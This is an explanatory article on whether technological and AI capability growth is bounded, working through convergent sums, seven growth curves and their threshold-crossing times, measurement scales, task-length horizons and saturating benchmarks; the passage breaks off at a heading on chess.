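# Is technological progress bounded? Growth that levels off, and whether AI capability could stop short of a target

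## Why continued progress need not reach a given goal

Technological progress is growth in what tools and machines can do. It is bounded if it never exceeds some fixed level, however long it continues, and unbounded if it eventually passes every level. When progress is bounded, a technology can improve every year forever and still fall short of a particular goal, because gains that keep shrinking can add up to a finite total.

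This bears on whether artificial intelligence (AI) will ever match, and then exceed, human ability across all kinds of mental work. Many people reason that it must, because AI keeps improving and few people expect the improvement to end. On this view, the speed of progress affects only when AI overtakes us.

### Harris's three assumptions

A TED talk of June 2016 by the neuroscientist and writer Sam Harris is a clear statement of this reasoning. In *Can we build AI without losing control over it?* Harris (2016) asked his audience to picture two doors. Behind one, hardware and software stop improving for good, and he could think of nothing short of the destruction of civilisation that would bring this about. Behind the other, people go on improving their machines year after year, at some point build machines smarter than themselves, and risk losing control once those machines begin to improve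 themselves. Anyone who doubts that superintelligent AI is possible, he argued, must find fault with one of three assumptions. In the transcript they run:

1. "Intelligence is a matter of information processing in physical systems."
2. "we will keep going", by which he meant that people will go on making their machines more intelligent.
3. "we don't stand on a peak of intelligence, or anywhere near it, likely."

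People tend to drop the "likely" at the end when they retell the argument. *Sam Harris TED Talk* (Davey, 2016), a summary for the Future of Life Institute, omits it and presents the three assumptions as enough to make superintelligent AI inevitable. Harris also hedged in one other place, saying that we will eventually build general intelligence "unless we are interrupted".

He had a reason for each assumption. Brains are made of atoms and think flexibly, so matter can do it. Intelligence is so valuable, for curing cancer or understanding economies, that people will keep pursuing more of it. And the range of intelligence from a chicken through ordinary people to the mathematician John von Neumann very probably extends much further. He also said his argument did not depend on Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, or on exponential growth of any kind, since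 "any progress is enough to get us into the end zone".

### The missing premise

Even if all three assumptions are true, so that minds far above ours are possible and people never stop improving their machines, the machines may never match us, because none of the assumptions concerns the size of the improvements. Suppose a typical person scores 100 on some scale and the best machine scores 50. The machine gains 20 points in the next year, then 10, then 5, with each gain half the one before. It improves every year forever but never reaches 90, because its gains always total less than 40. A mind at 1,000 may still be possible, but these improvements would not produce one. Harris divided the future into stopping and continuing, and this case counts as continuing.

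Let C be a machine's present capability, T the level it must reach, and g₁, g₂, g₃ and so on its gains in successive years. Continued improvement means only that every gain is greater than zero. Reaching the goal requires that, for some number of years n, the sum g₁ + g₂ + … + gₙ is at least T − C. An argument that continued improvement will reach the goal therefore needs a further premise, that **the gains do not shrink so fast that their infinite sum stays at or below T − C**. If the infinite sum equals T − C exactly, the machine gets ever closer to the goal but never reaches it. The sizes of the gains depend on the scale used to measure capability, but whether the machine reaches T does not.

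The premise holds if every year brings a gain of at least some fixed amount d. The machine then arrives within about (T − C)/d years, however small d is, and Harris is right that speed affects only the date. Even gains that shrink towards zero can add up to any total, if they shrink slowly enough.

Six years before the talk, the philosopher David Chalmers gave a version of the argument that assumes a minimum gain at each step. *The Singularity* (Chalmers, 2010) considers a chain of machines, each of which designs a successor more intelligent than itself by at least a fixed amount. If that amount is a ratio, and superintelligence is a set multiple of human intelligence, a finite number of steps is enough to reach it. At 10% a step, 49 steps give a hundredfold increase. The argument then depends on what Chalmers called the proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence always bring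 proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. He thought this was the most promising place to attack the argument. Perhaps a 10% increase yields only a 5% increase in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on, in which case the total gain would never exceed about 21%.

Walsh (2016), a computer scientist, made the same point in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* a few months before Harris spoke. He observed that an AI system could improve itself infinitely many times and still no more than double its intelligence, if each improvement is half the last. (This assumes the first gain is half the starting level.) Doubling may still be enough to surpass humans, since a machine that starts at 60% of human ability would approach 120%. Walsh was arguing against runaway growth, and he still expected superhuman AI within 30 or 40 years.

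Harris's conclusion may well still be true. The human level has no special standing in engineering, so it would be an odd coincidence if the gains ran out just below it. Chalmers considered the possibility that the limits of our capacity to create intelligence lie at exactly that point, and found little reason to believe it. In the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) also judge a plateau at or near human intelligence unlikely, at least for large collectives of AI systems, because people can copy digital systems, speed them up and pool what they learn in ways that brains do not allow. These are good reasons to believe the missing premise when the goal is human ability, but Harris's three assumptions do not supply them, and they become weaker as the goal rises above that level.

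Harris himself offered something similar. He said that electronic circuits run about a million times faster than biochemical ones, so a machine no smarter than a team of university researchers would do 20,000 years of their work in a week. That speed would matter a great deal once such a machine existed, but it doesn't show that we can build one. Walsh doubted that speed would do much even then. Adapting an idea from the science fiction author Vernor Vinge, he wrote that a dog that thinks faster is still unlikely to play chess.

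### Targets and measures

*It's not Intelligence*, a Conscious Entities blog post on the talk, responds to the claim that AI will keep getting better by asking "better at what?" The post distinguishes computation, inventiveness and agency, and points out that decades of growth in computing speed need not improve the other two. Its remark that AI showed few signs of original thought is out of date. Genewein and colleagues list mathematical results that AI systems produced in 2026, including a proof that solutions of the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can blow up in finite time. But the question is still fair, because improvement in one ability is weak evidence that another will improve.

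*Capability* is what a technology or AI system can do, and a *measure* is a score used to estimate it. A *target*, or threshold, is a fixed level of capability whose arrival someone wants to forecast. *Bounded growth* never exceeds some finite level, and its *asymptote*, or ceiling, is the level it gets ever closer to but never passes. A *plateau* is a long period with little or no improvement, whatever the cause. So a technology can plateau with no ceiling nearby, and its ceiling, if it has one, can be far above what its users want.

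Two targets dominate discussion of AI. Genewein and colleagues define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system at roughly the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks, and artificial superintelligence (ASI) as one that exceeds large groups of human experts in virtually every domain. They picture an ASI reliably beating tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem with the technology of 2010. They specify a date because people become more capable as their tools improve, which would otherwise keep raising the target. Other writers define the targets differently. Chalmers put superintelligence at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse, which is much vaguer and possibly much further away.

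The choice of target greatly affects the arrival time in a model by the AI researcher Mikhail Burtsev. In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, Burtsev (2026) set present capability at 0 and the ceiling of the current research approach at 1, and placed AGI at 0.5 and ASI at 0.8. He then computed when capability would first reach each target. In his baseline, AI does not help with AI research. He chose the speed of progress so that AGI arrives after 24 years, in 2050, broadly in line with surveys of experts. The same curve reaches ASI after 96 years. By his formula, a target at 0.99 would take almost 2,400 years, and the curve never reaches 1.

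Burtsev offers these numbers as illustrations. When he added very strong feedback, with AI speeding up AI research, AGI came after 4.5 years and ASI less than six months later, but the ceiling did not change.

Arguments about real AI systems often rely on measures such as the time horizon and the Epoch Capabilities Index. The *time horizon* is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that an AI system can complete with a stated probability, usually 50%. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates it mainly from software tasks. According to the UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), METR's figure for leading models rose from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026, though a 50% success rate on software tasks does not imply that models can work as independently on other tasks. The *Epoch Capabilities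 Index*, from the research group Epoch AI, combines results from many benchmarks into a single scale, so that models can be compared even when no single test suits them all.

Unlike both, *effective compute* measures an input to AI. It is computing power adjusted for better algorithms, so doubling algorithmic efficiency counts the same as doubling the hardware. Genewein and colleagues multiply yearly growth of about 1.5 times in computing power per dollar, 2.5 times in spending and 3 times in algorithmic efficiency, and round the result down to tenfold a year. Estimating how much capability each tenfold increase adds is a separate and much harder problem.

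### Four claims under one word

Someone who says that AI will plateau may be making any of four claims.

The boldest claim is that a permanent ceiling lies below the target. In one scenario of the Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI possible futures*, AI runs into technical limits and settles into useful but narrow applications, short of general intelligence. The claim depends on the ceiling's height as well as its existence. Howey, in *Is Intelligence Asymptotic?*, suspects that intelligence does have a limit, citing chess, where the best programs' improvement slowed somewhere above a rating of 3,500, while the best humans seem to stall around 3,000. If AI in general follows that pattern, it will overtake humans despite having a ceiling.

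A more modest claim, which doesn't require a ceiling, is that growth will be too slow to matter. Suppose that each fixed step in capability takes ten times the effective compute of the step before, a version of what Genewein and colleagues describe as slow progress under diminishing returns. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, AI advances one step a year and reaches a target fifty steps away in fifty years. If effective compute only doubles each year, each step takes more than three years, and the same target takes more than 160. AI would still reach the target in principle, but for anyone making plans this may differ little from never reaching it. A breakthrough could still speed up slow progress, which it could not do if there were a true ceiling.

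Progress can also stall temporarily when one source of improvement gives out before another takes over. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) argues that basic language models levelled off and that training them to reason produced a second rise, which may itself now be flattening. Burtsev's model also allows for temporary stalls, because its ceiling applies to one research paradigm and a new architecture or training method can raise it. The record so far suggests that past scares reflected temporary stalls. According to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), critics said in 2022 that deep learning was reaching diminishing returns, and progress has since passed each predicted plateau. The paper rightly adds that a plateau could still come.

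A scenario that ends at a fixed date cannot distinguish between these three. In *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, a working paper published by the OECD, Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) found it plausible that progress would stall, slow, continue or accelerate by 2030, and did not assign probabilities. In their stall scenario, AI in 2030 is roughly as capable as it was in October 2025, a level that the models of 2026 have already passed. Even if progress did stall until 2030, that would not show whether a new method would arrive in 2031 or the stall would continue.

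The last claim is that people will halt progress by choice. Chalmers allowed for this with his "defeaters", which include disinclination and active prevention as well as disasters. Harris thought there was "no brake to pull". But Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported in July that, according to OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, a security breach at the AI company Hugging Face had forced OpenAI to pause its own model training. Altman also said that developers might have to pace their work so that society could adapt.

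In November Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, announced that his company had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him calling the delay very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks would barely show on a chart of capability against time. A longer halt would look just like a ceiling, but it would last only as long as the decision to pause.

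## Growth curves and when each one crosses a threshold

Whether shrinking gains add up to a finite total depends on how quickly they shrink. Suppose a technology gains 1 point in its first year, 1/4 in its second, 1/9 in its third, and so on, with 1/n² in year n. After ten years it has gained about 1.55 points, and its total will never exceed π²/6, or about 1.645. If the gains were instead 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, with 1/n in year n, they would also shrink towards zero, but their total would grow without limit.

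If the gain in year n is 1/n, the total grows without limit, as Nicole Oresme proved in the fourteenth century. The usual argument groups the gains. The third and fourth, 1/3 and 1/4, add up to more than 1/2, and so do the next four, the next eight, and so on. The groups never run out, so the total eventually passes any number. But each group is twice as long as the one before, so the total grows very slowly. It is only about 14.4 after a million years, and it would take more than 5 × 10⁴² years to reach 99.

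The line between the two cases is sharp in theory and nearly invisible in practice. Gains of 1/nᵖ have a finite total if p is greater than 1, and an unlimited one if p is 1 or less. With p = 1.01 the total after a thousand years is about 7.3, against 7.5 with p = 1. Yet the first has a ceiling near 100.6 and the second has none. (The first does pass 99 in the end, after roughly 10¹⁸⁰ years.)

### The crossing time

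Most models of growth tie progress to the level already reached and leave the date out of it. Let y be capability, t the time in years, and g(y) the speed of growth at level y, in points a year, so that dy/dt = g(y). At that speed, a small further distance dy takes a time of dy/g(y). Journey times by car work the same way, with each stretch of road divided by the speed over it. Adding up all the small stretches from the starting level y₀ to the target T gives the crossing time:

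**time to reach T = ∫ dy/g(y), with y running from y₀ to T**

If the integral is infinite, the technology never reaches the target. When the target T is finite and g is continuous, this can happen only if g falls to zero at T or at some level below it, because a speed that stays above some positive minimum covers any finite distance in a finite time.

If the target is exactly at that level, whether the technology reaches it depends on how its speed falls as it gets close. Suppose the ceiling and the target are both 100 and the technology starts at 1. If its speed equals the distance left, 100 − y, the integral is infinite and the technology keeps getting closer to 100 but never reaches it. If its speed is the square root of that distance, it arrives after 19.9 years. Garg (2026) uses the integral this way in *Equivalence of Finite- and Fixed-time Stability to Asymptotic Stability* to find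 conditions under which a system settles at its resting level by a definite time. Speeds like the square root are unusual because they fall infinitely steeply at the very end. For smoother laws, *Accumulating diffusion zeros and long-time dynamics of one-dimensional stochastic differential equations* (2026) includes a proof that the quantity never reaches its resting level, even with random shocks, provided the shocks also die away there.

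The same integral determines whether a quantity becomes infinite at a finite date. Ichida (2026), in *Criteria for memory-induced blow-up in distributed delay differential equations*, states the standard result. If the integral stays finite as T goes to infinity, its limit is the date at which the quantity becomes infinite. If the integral grows without limit, the quantity keeps growing forever but is finite at every date.

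All this assumes that speed depends only on the present level. Ichida studies the case where it also depends on a fading memory of past levels. In one of his examples, the quantity rises at a constant speed without the memory, so it never becomes infinite, but with the memory it becomes infinite at a finite date. Technology may well have such a memory, since researchers build on accumulated earlier work, and a model that omits it can predict the wrong type of growth.

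### Seven curves

Seven growth laws cover most of the curves that people fit to technology data. In the formulas, ln is the natural logarithm, e is about 2.718, L is a ceiling, and a, c, k and s are positive constants that determine how fast the curve grows.

| Curve | Plain meaning | Speed of growth, dy/dt | Time from y₀ to T |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | The same gain every year | a | (T − y₀)/a |
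| Exponential | The same percentage gain every year | ky | ln(T/y₀)/k |
| Power law (p below 1) | The percentage gain falls as the level rises | c yᵖ | (T¹⁻ᵖ − y₀¹⁻ᵖ)/(c(1 − p)) |
| Logarithmic | Each further point takes about 2.7 times as long as the last | s e^(y₀ − y) | (e^(T − y₀) − 1)/s |
| Hyperbolic | The percentage gain rises in step with the level | c y² | (1/y₀ − 1/T)/c |
| Logistic | Exponential at first, with a brake that tightens steadily up to the ceiling | ky(1 − y/L) | (1/k) ln[T(L − y₀)/(y₀(L − T))] |
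| Gompertz | The percentage gain itself shrinks by a fixed percentage every year | ky ln(L/y) | (1/k) ln[ln(L/y₀)/ln(L/T)] |

The last two times apply only when T is below L. If T is at L or above it, the technology never gets there.

Linear, exponential, power-law and hyperbolic growth are all cases in which y grows at a speed proportional to yᵖ. Linear growth has p = 0, exponential growth has p = 1, and any p above 1 gives hyperbolic growth. When p is 1 or less, the crossing time grows without limit as the target T rises. When p is above 1, the term containing T in the crossing-time formula shrinks to zero as T rises, so even an infinite target has a finite crossing time. Values of p below 1 can describe a field in which each advance requires more research than the last.

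The logistic and Gompertz curves are both sigmoids, or S-curves. Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, split any such curve into a growth rate k and a damping term, which starts at 1 and falls to 0 at the ceiling. For the logistic curve the damping term is 1 − y/L, where y is the current level and L is the ceiling. While y is far below L, this term is almost exactly 1, so early growth is nearly exponential. The logistic curve stops accelerating at half its ceiling, while the Gompertz curve stops at about 37% and spends much longer on the upper part of the climb.

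### From 1 to 100

Suppose capability is 1 today and the target is 100. To make the curves easy to compare, they all start at roughly the same speed, between half a point and one point a year. The exponential curve doubles every year, so its rate k is ln 2, or about 0.693. The hyperbola starts at the same speed as the exponential, the logistic curves use the same k, and each Gompertz curve has the k that makes its starting speed ln 2. The curves reach the target in the following order, from soonest to latest.

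| Curve | Level after t years | Ceiling | Years to reach 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperbolic | 1/(1 − t ln 2) | none | 1.4 |
| Exponential | 2ᵗ | none | 6.6 |
| Logistic | L/(1 + (L − 1)2⁻ᵗ) | 200 | 7.6 |
| Logistic | as above | 101 | 13.3 |
| Gompertz | L^(1 − e^(−kt)) | 200 | 15.5 |
| Gompertz | as above | 101 | 40.9 |
| Linear | 1 + t | none | 99 |
| Power law (square root) | √(1 + t) | none | 9,999 |
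| Logarithmic | 1 + ln(1 + t) | none | about 10⁴³ |
| Logistic or Gompertz | as above | 99 | never |

Every curve with a ceiling above 100 reaches the threshold sooner than three of the five curves with no ceiling. The logistic curve with a ceiling of 200 reaches it only one year after pure exponential growth does. The logarithmic curve has no ceiling, but it would take longer than the age of the universe (about 1.4 × 10¹⁰ years) to reach the threshold, so its being unbounded has no practical importance.

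A ceiling's effect depends on where it lies relative to the target. A ceiling of 1,000, ten times the target, delays the logistic curve by less than two months compared with the exponential. With a ceiling of 101, the logistic curve takes twice as long as the exponential. After that, each tenfold narrowing of the gap between ceiling and target adds about 3.3 years, so with a ceiling of 100.1 the curve takes 16.6 years. Even a ceiling very close above the target therefore delays the logistic curve surprisingly little, but one just below the target prevents the curve from ever reaching it.

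This leniency depends on how a logistic curve slows down. Sandberg and colleagues plot sigmoids that have the same ceiling and the same history up to the inflection point, but close the remaining gap at very different speeds because their damping terms fade differently. If the logistic damping term is squared, to (1 − y/L)², a ceiling of 200 gives a crossing time of 9.1 years, not much longer than before, but a ceiling of 101 gives about 158 years instead of 13.3. Burtsev's baseline curve approaches its ceiling in this slower way, taking 99 times as long to get 99% of the way there as to get halfway.

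Arrival times also depend on the target. Raising it from 100 to 200 adds one year for the exponential curve, a hundred years for the linear curve, and less than three days for the hyperbola. The square root curve now takes 39,999 years in total, and the logarithm takes about 10⁸⁶. The logistic curve with a ceiling of 200, well above the old target, never reaches the new one. It is therefore more useful to ask when, if ever, capability will reach a stated level than to ask whether progress is bounded.

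### Soon, absurdly late and never

A technology may reach a target *soon*, meaning within a period for which people make plans, *absurdly late*, meaning after so long that the arrival has no practical meaning, or *never*. An unbounded growth curve excludes only the last outcome, while a bounded curve can lead to any of the three, depending on how high its ceiling is and how the curve approaches it.

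Faster progress can bring an absurdly late crossing much closer, but it can't get a technology past its ceiling, though "absurdly late" and "never" may look alike to planners. On the logarithmic curve, the technology takes 10⁴³ years to reach 100. If every gain were ten times as large, it would take about 20,000 years, and if every gain were twenty times as large, it would take 140. Such an improvement is large but not unimaginable. On the logistic curve with a ceiling of 99, increasing k only brings the technology close to 99 sooner. It can't reach 100 unless the ceiling rises.

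There is no natural boundary between "soon" and "absurdly late". A square-root curve, for example, takes almost ten thousand years to cross the threshold, a wait that is neither short nor cosmic in scale. For most decisions about technology, though, anything beyond a century or two counts as absurdly late.

### Where the hyperbola breaks down

The hyperbola is the only one of the seven curves whose formula gives an infinite level at a finite date. In the worked example, it reaches 100 after 1.43 years and infinity after 1.44, just over five days later.

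*Financial bubbles* (2014) gives a numerical example of how this happens. A population grows at 2% a year and takes 34.65 years to double. Its growth rate doubles each time the population does, so the next doubling takes about 17.3 years, the one after that 8.7, and so on. These times add up to 69.3 years, and the population doubles infinitely many times before then. This is Walsh's halving sum again, with waiting times in place of gains.

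Feedback between two things that help each other grow is enough to produce such a curve. *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (2020) surveys models of this type, including Taagepera's 1979 model, which links population and technology and gives hyperbolic growth for some parameter values. In another, several means of production can together give infinite output at a finite date, though none could alone.

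The best-known hyperbola in the study of growth comes from a November 1960 paper in *Science*, in which the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve to almost 2,000 years of population estimates. The curve became infinite in late 2026, with a margin of error of five and a half years either way (Gibbs, 2026, *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*). The exact day was a joke, since 13 November was von Foerster's birthday. That day has now passed, with a little over 8 billion people alive.

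According to a historian whom Gibbs interviewed, the formula's projections stayed fairly accurate until about 1993. But on a hyperbola like this one, each doubling takes only about half the time left before the curve reaches infinity. Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, puts the doubling time at about 30 years in 1960, five years by 2016 and six months by the end of 2025. Human pregnancy lasts nine months, so biology would have ruled out a six-month doubling long before people ran out of room.

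Hart (2026), in *News just in*, dates the second billion of world population to 1926, 121 years after the first. The population then took 48 years to reach 4 billion and another 48 to reach 8 billion, in 2022. If growth had been hyperbolic, the last doubling would have taken about half as long as the one before it. Equal doubling times indicate exponential growth instead. The percentage growth rate has been falling since, mainly because women now have 2.2 children on average, down from five in 1960. The population is expected to peak at 10.3 billion towards the end of this century.

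Von Foerster never believed the population would become infinite, according to Rocha (2026), who discussed the paper with him. In *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, Rocha writes that von Foerster wanted to show how hopeless it is to extrapolate a fixed model of a system that can regulate itself.

The infinity in such a formula is best read as a sign that the model fails before reaching that point. The data support the rule that growth speeds up with size only over the observed range of sizes, but the formula extends that rule to every size, including sizes for which no food, space, energy or time exists. *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* (2024) describes this reading, in which growth has to slow before the critical date. It also describes a rival reading, popular in Big History (the study of the past from the Big Bang onwards), in which the date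 signals a coming transition in technology or society. The rival reading is weaker, because some change can usually be found near any date. One such model put a singularity in income per person at 2005, close to the financial crisis of 2008, and the paper treats the match as essentially a coincidence.

One extra factor removes the infinity from von Foerster's growth law. *Verhulst correction to Doomsday model*, a blog post named after the nineteenth-century mathematician who devised the logistic curve, multiplies the law by 1 − (N/M)^μ. Here N is the population, M is the largest population the world can support, and μ sets how abruptly growth slows. While N is small, the factor is close to 1 and the curve is a hyperbola. As N nears M, the factor goes to zero and the curve levels off, forming an S shape.

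Applying the same correction to the worked example, with μ = 1, gives dy/dt = (ln 2)y²(1 − y/L). Capability reaches 100 after 1.47 years if the ceiling is 200, after 1.56 years if it is 101, and never if it is 99. Growth accelerates until capability is two-thirds of the way to its ceiling, whereas logistic growth stops accelerating halfway. So hyperbolic feedback can make capability reach a target much sooner, but only if the target is below the ceiling.

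The brake has to depend on the level for this to work. *Numerical integration of blow-up problems on the basis of non-local transformations* (2017) includes a test equation whose brake depends on time instead: dy/dt = (2 − t)y², starting from y = 1. Growth would turn into decline at t = 2, but the solution becomes infinite at about t = 0.59. Real shortages and bottlenecks mostly do depend on the level, because they get worse as the system grows, which is why finite systems follow S-curves.

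Hyperbolic curves can also start to slow well before the date at which they would reach infinity. In *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, Johansen and Sornette fitted population and economic data with a critical date of 2052, give or take ten years, and noted that population growth had already peaked in 1970, about 80 years earlier. They attribute this to friction and the finite size of the system. Genewein and colleagues expect that if AI speeds up AI research enough to make progress hyperbolic for a time, growth rates would also normally fall far before the singularity. They add that the point at which this would begin is unknown, because the automation of AI research has only just started.

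## How the choice of measure makes growth look bounded or unbounded

The growth curves in the last section treat capability as a number, but there is usually more than one way to measure it. A system that answers 90% of questions correctly has an error rate of 10%, odds of 9 to 1, and *log-odds* (the natural logarithm of the odds) of about 2.2. These measures describe the same performance but change differently as the system improves. If the score rises from 50% to 90%, then to 99% and 99.9%, the gains are 40 points, 9 points and 0.9 points, and the score can never pass 100%. The log-odds rise from 0 to 2.2, 4.6 and 6.9, in nearly equal steps, and have no upper limit.

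The same technology's growth can look bounded or unbounded depending on the scale. A logistic curve with a ceiling of 100% becomes a straight line in log-odds, which have no upper limit. Conversely, if a technology gains one point a year forever, its level y is 1, 2, 3 and so on, but y/(1 + y) is 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on, which seems to level off.

Converting a measure to another scale doesn't change how systems rank, or whether and when each one passes a target, as long as higher levels stay above lower ones. For example, a target of 95% becomes 2.94 in log-odds, and a system passes both on the same day. But the conversion can change whether progress is exponential, slowing, or past its inflection point.

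Stretching a scale removes a ceiling only if the ceiling is at the top of the scale, where no targets lie beyond it. If no system can ever score above 90%, none can have log-odds above 2.2, and a target of 95% is out of reach on both scales.

### Step reliability and task length

Suppose a task consists of n steps, a system gets each step right with probability p whatever happened on the others, and a single mistake ruins the task. The system then completes the task with probability pⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.5 gives the length of task that it completes half the time:

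**n = ln(0.5)/ln(p)**

| Accuracy per step, p | Gain in p | Steps completed half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | – | 7 |
| 0.99 | 0.09 | 69 |
| 0.999 | 0.009 | 693 |
| 0.9999 | 0.0009 | 6,931 |

Each gain in accuracy, p, is a tenth of the one before, and all future gains together can't take p past 1, but each gain multiplies the length by about ten. When p is close to 1, the length is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate, so halving the error rate doubles the length. If the error rate falls by the same percentage every year, accuracy levels off as it approaches 100%, while length grows exponentially.

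The formula does not guarantee that errors will keep falling. If p can never exceed 0.995, length cannot exceed 138 steps. Such a system can reach a target of 100 steps but not one of 200, whichever scale is used.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, used this calculation to argue that tests made of short questions can make progress look slower than it is. As the length doubles from 1 step to 2, 4 and 8, the accuracy needed per step rises from 0.5 to 0.71, 0.84 and 0.92, in ever smaller gains. They then measured how long language models can keep going on a task whose individual steps are almost trivial. They gave each model a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. On every turn they named a word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. The model needed no outside knowledge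 and no plan of its own, so any failure came from carrying out the steps.

They tested seven models from two families, Qwen3 and Gemma3, without letting them write out any reasoning. All but the smallest in each family were nearly perfect on the first turn, so a one-step test would have shown almost no difference between most of them. But within 15 turns, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, was getting the total right less than half the time. Larger models stayed accurate for many more turns than smaller ones, and the benefit of size did not seem to diminish, though the researchers declined to fit a law to it because they had at most four sizes per family.

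A second test measured the longest list of words that a model could add up in one go with at least 80% accuracy. Models that answered directly managed no more than about six words. Among the leading reasoning models of 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120, Claude Sonnet 4 432 and GPT-5 2,176. If the steps were independent, these lengths would correspond to accuracies of about 99.81%, 99.95% and 99.99% per step. GPT-5's list was 18 times as long as Gemini 2.5 Pro's, although its implied accuracy per step was less than a fifth of a percentage point higher.

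Sinha and colleagues accept that adding up numbers from a list is far from running a software project, and they call improvement on their task necessary but not sufficient for long real-world work. Their scoring also gives no credit for noticing and repairing a mistake, though correcting errors could greatly raise a ceiling. Suppose a system stuck at p = 0.995 tries every step three times and takes the majority answer. If its errors were independent, the majority would be wrong only about 0.0075% of the time, and the limit of 138 steps would rise to roughly 9,270. When Sinha and colleagues tried majority voting on one of the Gemma models, it helped only marginally, probably because a model's repeated attempts tend to go wrong in the same places.

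### Whether steps fail independently

The formula assumes that accuracy stays constant throughout a task, but it fell in the running-total experiment. A model that fails half the time by turn 15 has an average accuracy of about 95.5% per turn, well below its near-perfect start. The decline came partly from the growing length of the conversation and partly from what Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning, in which a model becomes more likely to make mistakes when the conversation contains its earlier ones. The more wrong answers they planted in the conversation history, the worse the model did on turn 100, and larger models showed the effect too. Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering did not.

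On more realistic tasks, the assumption at first seemed to hold. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that a constant chance of failure for each minute a human would need for the task fitted METR's data about as well as METR's own curve. An AI agent would then have a half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Doubling a task's length would square the agent's chance of success, and the length at which it succeeds 80% of the time would be about a third of its half-life. METR's paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) reports shorter 80% lengths, between a sixth and a quarter of the 50% lengths.

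Hamilton (2026) refitted the data with a curve in which the failure rate can change during a task. Ord accepted the result and concluded that failure rates probably decline as a task goes on. If so, agents would do better than the half-life model predicts on tasks longer than their 50% horizon, and worse on shorter ones.

In an extreme case of a declining failure rate, an agent fails at the first step with probability 1/4, at the second with probability 1/9, at the third with probability 1/16, and so on. Its chance of still being right is 75% after one step, 54.5% after ten and 50.5% after a hundred. It never falls to 50%, so the agent has an infinite horizon by the usual measure, even though it can't complete a single step with 80% reliability.

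The fitted curves may not show a declining failure rate at all, however, because the long tasks and the short tasks are different tasks. Imagine that half of all tasks are easy, with a 90% chance of success for each hour of work, and half are hard, with a 50% chance. The average success rate is 70% on one-hour tasks, 53% on two-hour tasks and 36% on four-hour tasks. A constant failure rate that starts at 70% would give 49% and 24% instead. So the failure rate appears to fall, though it is constant within every task. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that horizon curves of the usual shapes can never rule out a failure rate that *rises* during each task, however precisely researchers measure them. (Ord had noted the problem of mixed tasks in a footnote to his first paper.)

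There is good evidence that tasks of equal length do differ. METR runs each AI system several times on most tasks. If success depended only on task length and luck, about 60% of these sets of runs would be all successes or all failures. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) found that 83% were.

Zhao also tested directly whether a step is equally hard wherever it occurs. He gave the model Qwen3-8B 100 chains of simple arithmetic, in which each result feeds into the next, and ran each chain eight times at 24 steps and eight times at 48. The model got all of the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the chain ended there, but in only 573 of 800 when it continued to 48. A second model, gpt-oss-20b, showed a bigger drop on chains of 48 and 96 steps. The longer list of numbers in the prompt accounted for most of the drop in the first model and about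 half of it in the second.

A model therefore has no single p, and no formula can safely convert its score on short questions into a task length. But near 100% accuracy, a difference too small to notice on a short test can still determine whether a system finishes a long task.

### Tests that fill up

Most AI benchmarks report a percentage, so their curves have to flatten eventually. Scores on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems from Epoch AI, came close to 100% within fourteen months. The best score at its launch in July 2025 was about 5% (QbitAI, 2026, *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*). GPT-5 Pro later reached 13% (Epoch AI, *FrontierMath Tier 4*), and GPT-5.4 Pro scored 38% (Epoch AI, *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*). In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% (OpenAI, *GPT-6 Astra*).

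The last score comes from a revised version of the test. According to the wiki systems-analysis.ru, this version has 43 problems, two of them public, and the main scores use only the private ones, so a score of 97.6% means 40 problems solved out of 41. Models can solve at most one more, so the curve will stay nearly flat however much their mathematical ability improves. Switching to log-odds does not help, because the log-odds are 3.7 with 40 problems solved and infinite with 41, so the scale above 3.7 depends on a single problem.

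The ability extends beyond what the test measures. Mathematicians had recently shown that infinitely many pairs of primes are at most 240 apart, and OpenAI also reports in its announcement that GPT-6 Astra helped lower that figure to 186.

A full score can also overstate an ability. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that models might have been exposed to these flaws before, so it built a new version using flaws from June to August 2026. Astra scored 39% on the new version. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 78.5% on the old version and 5.5% on the new one. Astra's score was therefore about a quarter higher than Sol's on the old version, but about seven times Sol's on the new one.

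The same model can score near the maximum on a test or well below it, depending on how the test is set up. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar game-like environments, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only the notes it selected, and 99.9% with software that preserved its earlier reasoning, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. A plateau at 62.7% would have been due to the test's set-up as much as to the model.

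### The ceiling in chess

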